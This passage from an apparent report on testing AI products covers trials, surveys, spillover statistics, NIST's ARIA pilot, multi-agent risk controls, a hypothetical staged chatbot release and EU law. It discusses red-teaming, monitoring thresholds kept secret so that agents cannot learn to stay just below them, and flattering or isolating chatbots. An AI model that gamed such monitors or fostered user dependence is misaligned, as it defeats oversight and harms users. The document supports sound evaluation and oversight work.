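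A study of a ban shows what happens when people suddenly lose a tool they have built their work around, but they might have managed well if they had never had it. A study of an outage at the companion chatbot would have the same problem. A user who loses the chatbot for an evening might phone a friend or wait for it to come back, and neither response would show how a year of use had affected them.

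An interruption in access to an AI tool reveals more about the tool's effects if access later returns. From 12 June to 1 July 2026, a US export-control order cut every customer off from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares how often projects accepted code from the model's users before its release, while it was available, during the suspension and after its return, with developers who had never used it as the control group. A steady trend could explain a rise in acceptance when the model was released, but not a rise at release, a fall at suspension and another rise when it returned. The strongest model still available during the suspension scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test, yet the paper's title states that higher-scoring models did not get more work done. Because the study compares two good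 models, it does not show what developers would achieve without AI.

### Following the same people for a year

Panel surveys can last much longer than most trials. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, then surveyed them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being through less interaction with people. Because the survey recorded each person's initial well-being, researchers can at least distinguish people who were already unhappy from those who became unhappy later.

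But only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. Suppose 20% of them had got worse. The true share among all 1,182 could then be between 7% and 70%, depending on how many of the 743 who didn't answer had also got worse. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts for it. This narrows the range, but only if the model of who returns is right, and nobody can check it against the people who didn't answer.

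Two surveys a year apart also leave the order of events unclear. Someone might lose a job in March, stop going out in April and turn to Character.AI in May. In the survey results, that person would look the same as someone the chatbot had isolated. Short monthly surveys would help more than another long one at the end.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

Researchers can't randomly assign AI to half of the American economy, so economists often compare employment with its past trend. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–19 trend. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, put the actual number of these jobs at about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million on the trend. *Fewer Rungs* attributes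 the gap to employers not hiring workers, rather than to layoffs.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which years set the trend. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) put it at 2.3 million jobs, based on hiring patterns from 2010 to 2019. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's own chief economist, Gad Levanon, used only 2015 to 2019 and got about 3 million. The definitions of white-collar work also differ. Levanon's 3 million is 8% of the jobs his trend predicts, which implies about 34.5 million actual jobs, well above the 31.9 million in the November report.

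Levanon assumes that employment would have kept growing by 1.9% a year. If the growth rate had fallen to 1.5% for reasons unrelated to AI, his estimated shortfall would shrink from 3 million to about 2.1 million. All three estimates show a shortfall, but none of them can show how much of it AI caused.

Levanon does argue that AI is a likely cause, because the gap has widened since early 2023 and reached about 8% in finance, information and professional services alike, while output in these industries has kept growing. However, the timing of the first losses suggests other causes. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) dates the peak in these industries to April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Axios suggests that employers had hired too many people during the pandemic, streamlined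 their work, and begun cutting costs in anticipation of AI. The November report also mentions higher interest rates.

When people act in anticipation of AI, it becomes ambiguous whether AI caused the resulting change. If a bank stops hiring juniors because its managers expect AI to do their work next year, AI has in a sense kept those juniors out of jobs before doing any of the work. A regulator would want to know about that, but it isn't evidence of what the models can do.

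A better clue comes from industries that use AI widely, where the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average. In the economy as a whole, the share was almost unchanged. This comparison removes anything that affected all industries equally, but not pandemic overhiring, which may have been worst in the industries that later took up AI. Economists could better isolate AI's effect by comparing firms that grew equally fast during the pandemic but adopted AI at different times.

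Any comparison with a trend should also be run on placebo dates, when nothing happened, to see how large a gap the method finds there. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) tested the common belief that people stopped asking strangers for information once they could ask a chatbot. In its main estimate, covering the first six months, requests rose slightly relative to other posts, but the rise was within the range found on placebo dates. The paper does not attribute later changes to ChatGPT because, by 2024, AI summaries on search pages were giving people a reason not to visit Reddit, while search engines were also sending more visitors there, and some of the posts looked machine-written.

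### When one person's use affects another

Most trials assume that one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. This assumption fails when there is spillover, an effect on people who didn't receive the treatment or use the product. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) describes how a flattering chatbot could harm a user's partner or friends, who may never have used it, by making the user more certain of being right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. The paper is conceptual and doesn't estimate how common this is.

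A trial can understate harm if the effects spill over to its control group. Suppose that pupils at a school spend ten hours a week with one another, that two pupils meet only when both feel like it, and that having a companion chatbot makes a pupil feel like it 20% less often. If a random half of the pupils get the chatbot, users will average 7.2 hours a week with schoolmates and non-users 9, because non-users also lose time with friends who have the chatbot. The trial would measure a loss of 1.8 hours, the difference between the two groups. But if every pupil had the chatbot, the average would fall from 10 hours to 6.4, a loss of 3.6 hours, which is twice what the trial measured.

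In a competition, a randomized trial can instead overestimate the benefit of giving everyone the AI. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs and a random half get an AI that improves their applications. If 60 people with the AI are hired and 40 without it, the AI seems to raise a person's chance of being hired by 20 percentage points. But if all 200 get the AI, there are still only 100 jobs, so the average chance stays at 50%.

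Testers can deal with both errors by randomising whole groups. In the school example, they would give the chatbot to everyone in some schools and nobody in others, and find the full loss of 3.6 hours. If they added schools where only half the pupils had it, they could also measure the hour that non-users lose. The group should be large enough to contain most of the spillover. For an office assistant that changes how colleagues divide their work, the right group may be a firm. For a hiring program, it has to be a whole region, because an applicant rejected by one employer will apply to others nearby.

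Randomising groups is expensive because people in the same group resemble one another. Pupils at one school share teachers and neighbourhoods, so the fiftieth pupil adds less information than the first. If each group has $m$ members, and a share $\rho$ of the variation in the outcome lies between groups (the intra-group correlation), the number of people per arm becomes:

$$n_{\text{groups}}=n\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)$$

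For an effect of 0.1, $n$ was about 1,600. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, so each arm needs about 5,500 people in 110 groups. If the groups are schools, using larger ones hardly reduces the number needed. With 500 pupils per school, each arm would still need about 83 schools and more than 41,000 pupils, and no school size would bring the number of schools per arm below 80.

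This is a serious obstacle for anything that has to be tested on regions. At the same correlation, splitting the 50 US states into two equal halves would reliably detect only effects of about 0.18 or more, however many people the researchers surveyed. Regions may differ less than this correlation implies, which would help, but testers have to estimate the correlation from earlier data before they start. They also lose 50 people at once whenever a school drops out.

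For a popular chatbot, there may be no unexposed group left to compare users with. Even if control schools ban it, their pupils can use it on their phones at home. Testers can still randomise who gets something that the company controls, such as a new memory feature or a less flattering version, as long as they do it before everyone has it.

### How far the evidence lags in education

Strong causal evidence is scarce even in education, which should be one of the easier subjects to study because schools already divide people into groups and test them. A November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford found only 52 studies with such evidence among 1,686 papers on AI in education, or about 3%. Eight months earlier, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) had found 20. None of those 20 tested students in American schools, but five of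 the new studies do.

Researchers had attempted more causal studies than these 52. Of the 868 papers added since the earlier review, 201 were trials or quasi-experiments, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard. An AI did the first screening and may have wrongly rejected some studies.

The studies that passed were mostly short. Some American studies found that gains in learning lasted between three days and a week, and Walker and colleagues say that the evidence does not yet show whether the gains last longer. Students generally learned more when they used AI to understand new material than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Students often reported a better experience without learning any more. Self-reports could be similarly misleading in trials of companion chatbots, which rely heavily on asking people how they feel.

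In one trial in the review, researchers observed spillover directly. When they gave teachers an AI support tool, the teachers' students became less motivated and less confident. If the researchers had measured only the teachers' time, they might have judged the tool a success.

The review also describes a way to study the effects of a product that everyone can already use. After ChatGPT's release, students on a mathematics platform spent less time on practice problems written as text, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems that used graphs. In supervised tests, they then did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. The study compared each student's results on the two types of problem, so differences between diligent and lazy students can't explain the result. Something else could have made text problems harder to learn in the same months, but it is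 hard to think of a plausible cause.

By the time a study appears, the product it tested has often changed. The OpenAI and MIT trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's main model. The study of the Fable 5 suspension also looked at eight upgrades within two families of Claude models, all between February and September 2026. Several of the models used at the start of a trial lasting one school year would be replaced before it ended. Testers can partly address this problem by testing a behaviour that successive models share, such as giving the answer before the student has tried. They could also keep the same schools enrolled and randomise each new version among them, so that they don't have to recruit a new sample each time.

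### Accumulative risk and the lessons of social media

The designs described so far work for changes that testers have already thought to measure. Li and colleagues address harms that nobody is measuring because no single event draws attention to them. Their October 2026 paper describes accumulative AI risk, which develops as people and AI systems interact repeatedly and each exchange affects the next. In their example, a person keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts, and other explanations become harder to consider.

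Their main claim, which they call the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, is that safety work focused on catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents will underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. These harms are less noticeable, their causes are harder to separate from the rest of a person's life, and measuring them requires choosing which outcomes to track, for how long, and against what comparison. Without ranking these harms above catastrophes, they argue that testers who find no bad reply in a sample should not infer that the product is safe for years of use, and this is hard to dispute.

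The paper then discusses mechanisms in social media that might also operate in chatbots. A feed selects posts based on what people click, and those posts affect what they click next. According to Li and colleagues, a chatbot could strengthen this feedback loop by writing new replies to fit the person instead of choosing from existing posts, inferring the person's fears and goals from what they write, remembering these in later sessions, and using them across different subjects. They present this as a hypothesis about design, not a measured difference in effects.

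The best argument that research on social media supports strong claims of harm is that feedback changes behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a study in which people whose outrage earned approval were more likely to express outrage again. Other research found that users with similar views cluster together and that information spreads selectively among them. People also differ in how susceptible they are, so an average effect near zero could hide a badly affected minority.

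Small average effects can matter too when a product has a billion users. Suppose that scores on a measure of some serious problem follow a normal distribution, that 5% of users score above the threshold for the problem, and that the product raises everyone's score by 0.1 standard deviations. The share above the threshold rises to about 6.1%, which is 11 million more people. A trial with a few hundred participants per arm would probably not detect this effect.

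Most of these findings, however, do not establish harm. The outrage study measured what people wrote, which may not match how angry they felt. Clustering does not show that anyone became more extreme. A study of adolescents found that social media use was associated with better well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. These associations do not show that social media use caused the differences. Harm to one group also does not necessarily outweigh benefits to another. Li and colleagues also cite research in which people felt less lonely just after using AI companions.

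This evidence supports the limited claim that repeated feedback can change what people do in ways that can't be seen in any single post. It does not support the claim that social media has made people in general unhappier or more extreme, and it supports even less the claim that chatbots will. Li and colleagues say much the same about their own comparison, which they use to identify mechanisms to investigate. But the uncertainty is not a good reason for a company to skip the investigation, because a null result from a short trial of light users would be no more conclusive.

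Remedies may also backfire. Li and colleagues cite a study which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. A chatbot that contradicted users whenever they repeated themselves might have the same effect, so its makers would have to test the remedy as carefully as the original product. Monitoring slow changes also puts users at risk, because it requires keeping the long, intimate histories that make them easiest to exploit. Li and colleagues want companies to collect as little data as possible, ask for consent and match the amount of evidence to the product, so that a tool for one isolated task would need far less than a permanent personal adviser.

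## Combining model-level and population-level results in decisions

The makers of a chatbot may release a new version every month or two, while a trial long enough to show whether the chatbot isolates people can take a year, so they can't run every kind of test on every version. They can use the slow trials to find out which quick tests are worth running, then use the results of those quick tests to decide what to investigate next.

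### How each kind of test improves the other

When a population-level test finds a failure, the testers should try to reduce it to a test a developer can run in an hour. Suppose a red team finds a dangerous drug combination that every pharmacy's program misses. Each vendor can then add that combination to the test prescriptions it runs before an update. OpenAI did something similar after its GPT-4o update, when it turned users' complaints about flattery into a score on a fixed set of messages.

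A weakness found in model tests can also suggest what to look for in the population. Suppose the tests show that the companion chatbot gives worse advice once a conversation passes 200 messages. How much this matters depends on how many conversations run that long. If 1% of its 10 million weekly conversations do, the weakness affects 100,000 conversations a week, probably among the users who depend on the chatbot most. The makers can check conversation lengths in their records, then see whether bad conversations are more common among the long ones.

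Model tests, simulations and attacks on a sealed copy of a network should come before release, because they don't expose the public to the new version. Randomised comparisons should run during a gradual release, while some people still have the old version. Counts from usage records, surveys of the same people over time and measures of whether decisions are becoming more alike must continue after release, because they depend on how people use the product. Each new version starts the sequence again, with the tests that earlier versions showed to be necessary.

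### NIST's pilot of three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried testing the same products in three ways through its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Model testing uses preset prompts, red-teaming has people attack the product, and field testing has people use it for ordinary purposes. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

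The tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. A television guide was not supposed to reveal plots, just as another product might have to protect private data. A meal planner had to respect people's diets, and a travel planner had to avoid stating falsehoods confidently. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation, so an application could not pass by refusing everything.

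In NIST (2025), seven annotators labelled 508 conversations, some more than once. Of their 630 clear yes-or-no judgements, 185 (29%) were violations. In a smaller set of judgements that NIST calls calibrated, 49 of 267 (18%) were violations. The two sets may cover different conversations, so the difference between these percentages does not measure the annotators' mistakes. Neither percentage estimates how often violations occur in ordinary use, because the conversations included deliberate attacks.

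NIST also published example risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because each had a different task, so the useful comparison is among the three scores for a single application. The television guide got its highest score in model testing and its lowest in field testing, and the reverse was true for the meal planner.

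The detailed scores suggest that ordinary users had not discovered a danger in the television guide. Field testers gave it middling marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying, but their answers about whether it had revealed spoilers produced a risk score of zero, the lowest possible. The published score for users' opinions matches the median of five answers, so the good result on spoilers did not affect it. A team that looked only at the total might have concluded that the guide was dangerous, tightened its safeguards and made it even less helpful.

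In these examples, an application's overall score is the highest of its three scores. This is a sensible precaution, because a good result in one kind of test cannot cancel a bad result in another. But it also means the meal planner's overall score of 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, which used eight prompts. The television guide's model test used only three.

Each session paired one tester with one application, so the pilot could not detect harm that builds up over months or passes between users. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not for oversight or certification. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations, which may encourage other organisations to run them. The pilot's main contribution is to show that the three kinds of test can give conflicting results for the same product, and that the reasons for the conflict matter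 more than the total score.

### The Gradient Institute's toolkit

Groups of agents need a different testing sequence because the aim is to test how they affect one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, proposes one for organisations that control all the agents involved. Testing begins with simple simulations, then moves to a realistic but isolated copy of the workplace, a small pilot with extra human supervision, and finally full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier stage, the organisation should find out why before continuing.

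A company might use personnel, computing and payroll agents together to set up each new employee. In a simulation, testers could withhold the employee's start date from the computing agent and see whether it asks for it or guesses. They could also add more agents to look for a point at which the group's behavior suddenly changes. Reid and colleagues also recommend rewording the agents' instructions, as in a robustness audit.

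The testers then need observational data, such as the agents' messages, their actions and the state of the company's files. If another model reads the logs, people should check a sample of its judgements, and do so again whenever the tasks, the agents' models or the connections between agents change.

To judge whether the group of agents is worth having, the company could compare its performance with that of a single agent doing all three jobs, the company's human staff, and the group itself at launch. Meanwhile, red-teamers would give two agents contradictory goals, cut off access to a tool, or replace the payroll agent with one that malfunctions.

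Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulation's failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality, with a larger factor for less trustworthy simulations. This fails when the simulation produces no failures, because zero times any factor is zero. It is safer to multiply the highest failure rate consistent with the result. After 300 independent runs without a failure, that rate is about 1%, so a safety factor of five gives about 5%. The choice of five is still a judgement, and testers can improve it only by comparing earlier simulations with what happened later.

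Reid and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the pilot stage. Supervisors watch a pilot more closely than they will watch the finished system, so they may quietly correct mistakes that nobody will correct later. The company should therefore reduce supervision to its normal level before the pilot ends.

### A staged release of the companion chatbot

Neither ARIA nor the toolkit was built for a harm that develops over months between one person and one chatbot, so the makers of the companion chatbot have to design their own sequence. Suppose that 1 million people use it, with ten conversations each per week. The makers have already set a limit of 100 bad conversations a week, or one in 100,000. They also decide that a new version must not reduce users' contact with friends by 10% or more compared with the old one. They write down these rules before testing begins:

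| Stage | Who takes part | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Model tests | Nobody new: the new version rewrites the replies in 1 million past conversations | More than 3 bad conversations found |
| Simulated cohort | 2,000 simulated users, half of them heavily attached, over 90 evenings | Contact with friends falls by 10% or more in any audited version |
| Release to 1%, for 12 weeks | 10,000 users, 10,000 others who keep the old version, and 600 heavily attached volunteers | 5 bad conversations found, or 10% less contact among the volunteers |
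| Release to 10%, for 4 weeks | 100,000 users, in whole towns | 23 bad conversations found |
| Wider release | Everyone except 10,000 users, who keep the old version for six months | More than 80 bad conversations found in a week |

The limits on bad conversations allow for a judge that finds only 80% of them. If the testers find $k$ cases, the highest expected number $\lambda$ that the result leaves open at 95% confidence satisfies:

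$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}=0.05$$

When $k=0$, this gives the rule of three. When $k=3$, $\lambda$ is about 7.75. Dividing that by 0.8 gives 9.7 bad conversations per million, just under the limit of ten. A version that would produce 20 bad conversations a week has about a 92% chance of passing. Suppose the judge finds one bad conversation and the new version passes.

In the simulation, contact with friends falls by 3% among ordinary users and 8% among heavily attached ones. The release can go ahead, but the makers now have a reason to study heavily attached users closely. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, only about 15 of the 10,000 people in the 1% release would be heavily attached, so the makers invite all 1,500 such users across the full user base to join a trial. Six hundred agree, and the makers give the new version to a randomly chosen half.

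During the 12 weeks, the 1% group has 1.2 million conversations. A version exactly at the limit would produce about 12 bad ones, of which the judge would find 9.6 on average. Stopping once the judge has found five would catch such a version 96% of the time. It would also stop a version with a fifth as many bad conversations about 5% of the time. The makers can check the total every day without raising these chances, because a running total never falls. The calculation assumes that bad conversations occur independently, so it will be less accurate if a few users account for most of them.

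The volunteers need a different rule. Suppose they spend an average of 5 hours a week with friends, with a standard deviation of 4 hours. The difference between two groups of 300 has a standard error of $4\sqrt{2/300}$, or about 0.33 hours. Reliably detecting a drop of half an hour would take far more attached users than the chatbot has. The makers therefore agree to stop if the estimated drop reaches half an hour, even if it is not statistically significant. If the new version has no effect, they will stop needlessly about 6% of the time, but if it reduces attached users' time with friends by a full hour a week, they will stop 94% of the time.

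After 12 weeks, the judge has found two bad conversations. Ordinary users see their friends as often as before, and ratings are higher than for the old version. But volunteers with the new version spend 4.2 hours a week with friends, compared with 5.0 for the other volunteers. Under the rule chosen in advance, this 16% loss should halt the release, even though the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 29%. Managers will point out that every other number looks good, but OpenAI's numbers also looked good before its GPT-4o update.

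The makers return the 1% group and the volunteers to the old version and read conversations that the volunteers have agreed to share. Suppose they notice that when a user's friend cancels a plan, the new version offers to keep the user company and seldom suggests rescheduling. They write 500 messages about cancelled plans and send them to both versions. The old version suggests rescheduling in 41% of its replies and the new one in 12%. The makers can quickly run the same test on every future version.

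The makers still have to show that the quick test measures the right thing. They retrain the new version until it suggests rearranging plans as often as the old one did, then repeat the trial with 600 other attached users. If contact with friends recovers, the test is a useful substitute for some later trials. If it doesn't, cancelled plans were not the main cause. The two trials will have used 1,200 of the 1,500 attached users, leaving only 300 for testing other explanations.

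If the repaired version passes, the makers can use the 10% stage to look for spillover between friends. That is why this stage covers whole towns, which they can compare with others. It raises the number of users gradually, as population pacing does with agents. With only a few towns, the makers can detect only a large effect, which is one reason to keep a comparison group after the wider release.

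### Who can act when no single model is at fault

The companion chatbot's makers can stop a release because they control it. When agents from several organisations work together, it may be unclear who should act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), gives an example in which a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Both agents filled in the form correctly, and each firm could truthfully say its agent had done nothing wrong.

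The report divides deployments by how much governance the agents have in common. Its proposals lead to different answers about who is responsible:

| Setting | Who holds the logs | Who can stop the agents | Who repairs the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | That organisation | That organisation |
| Several organisations share rules, as in a marketplace | Each signs its own records, and a shared log joins them | Each can stop its own agents, and the marketplace can slow or suspend them all | Each repairs its own agents, and together they change the shared rules |
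| Agents meet on the open internet | Each has only its own records | Each can stop only its own agents | Whoever runs the faulty part, if anyone can find them |

Under shared rules, the coffee firms could agree in advance on units and date formats, test their agents together, and name someone to settle disputes. A cooling-off period would give people time to notice the crates. The hop limits and quarantines that Microsoft Research proposed for its network would also need an operator with this kind of authority.

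A firm may not want to fix a failure that benefits it. Sellers whose agents keep prices high earn more, while their customers pay more. Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared agreement to require monitoring, and the marketplace to watch for matching price rises and suspend the agents involved. They also want the thresholds for automatic shutdowns kept secret, so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. The operator can still set a threshold in advance if it gives a sealed copy to an auditor.

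On the open internet, a faulty tool may spread through several registries and marketplaces, and no single operator can stop it everywhere. Automatic trading halts on stock exchanges offer a model for dealing with this. But according to Reid and colleagues, nobody has brought the operators of agent services together to arrange something similar, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business.

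Some harms also have no decisive contributor. In the earlier example of ten employers who reject the same applicant, a shared software vendor could find the pattern in its own records and fix it. If the employers used ten vendors whose products all ran on the same model, each vendor would hold only a tenth of the evidence. Reid and colleagues identify this as a gap and leave the legal remedy to lawyers and regulators. Until a remedy exists, firms can at least specify in their contract who holds the joint log, who has authority to stop the agents and who pays for repairs.

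### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause serious harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules apply to new models from 2 August 2025, and enforcement, including demands for information and recalls of models, starts on 2 August 2026.

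The European Commission describes the Code of Practice as a voluntary way to comply, and providers may show compliance by other means. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to much of the sequence described above. They set criteria for acceptable risk, add a safety margin, assess the model before release and monitor it afterwards. If the risk becomes unacceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Their monitoring must cover their own products that use the model, and they must give some outside evaluators free access. The Code also lists gradual release, guided by monitoring, as one possible safeguard.

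CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but can't loosen their criteria just before a release. For many risks, the criteria are tiers based on a model's capabilities. These tiers suit risks such as help with cyberattacks better than loneliness, which may depend more on how many people use a chatbot and for how long. Providers may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, except for a few risks that the Code specifies.

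The chapter covers models, not every product built on them. If the companion chatbot's makers rent a model from a large developer, these duties fall on the developer, who may never see the conversations. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

The EU's Digital Services Act bases its systemic-risk duties on a service's reach. They apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. Articles 34 and 35 require these services to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. They must assess the risks at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit.

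These duties apply to only some chatbots. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores its users' information and distributes it to the public, so a private conversation with a companion doesn't qualify. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, and a chatbot built into a very large social network is covered by that network's assessment. Neither applies to the hypothetical companion, which has 1 million users and no public posts. It could isolate thousands of people without its makers having to do a systemic-risk assessment under either Act, although consumer and data-protection law would still apply.

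### Cost, consent and other objections

A programme like this takes time and money that a small company may not have. If the judge flags 2,000 of the 1 million rewritten conversations and a clinician spends five minutes on each, the checking takes about 167 hours. The 12-week trial is a greater burden because it also delays improvements. If the new version fixes a serious fault, people using the old version will have that fault for another 12 weeks. The best approach is to run cheap tests first and decide how much further testing to do based on the possible harm. An urgent repair can go out quickly, with monitoring and a way to reverse it, while a change to the chatbot's personality can wait. Companies can also share test methods and equipment, as the Code encourages.

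Monitoring also intrudes on people who tell the chatbot things they would tell nobody else. Even with a tool like Clio, somebody has to read some of the flagged conversations, including some that turn out to be harmless. The makers can remove names and ask permission before reading long histories, but this doesn't eliminate the intrusion. For a product with little potential for harm, the intrusion may be a good reason to monitor less.

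The 10,000 people in the 1% release did not ask to be in an experiment. Companies often answer that releasing a version to everyone is also an experiment, and a worse one because it has no comparison group. This justifies testing an ordinary update gradually if users know that it may happen and can return to the old version, but not secretly giving the new version to people whom the makers already suspect it will harm. The heavily attached users should therefore be volunteers, with a clinician who can withdraw them. Volunteers may differ from those who refuse, so the makers will have to accept some uncertainty in the results. They also cannot get consent from every friend who might lose touch with a user, which is another reason to stop early.

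Publishing a successful attack can help the next attacker, particularly when many products run on the same model. Keeping it secret has drawbacks too. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes an ARIA red-teaming event in October 2024, at which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems. NIST did not publish the results, reportedly for political reasons, so other developers could not learn from them. A better arrangement is to send the working attack to every affected developer, allow a fixed time for repairs, then publish the type of failure, how often it occurred and whether the repair worked. Under the Code, a provider may not normally delay an outside evaluator's publication by more than 30 business days. That may not be enough time when hundreds of products need repair, but the Code allows a longer delay in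 exceptional cases.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies will run these tests for show. A company can set a limit so loose that no version will reach it, or choose testers who want the release to succeed. In their 2025 toolkit, Reid and colleagues recommend that red teams work independently of developers or have incentives that reward real stress testing. A company that lodged its rules with an outsider before the first result would also be unable to change them quietly. Neither measure stops a company from choosing a loose limit at the start, so people outside the company need to see the limit and the reasons for it while they can still object. They should also see which earlier releases the company delayed or withdrew because of a test.
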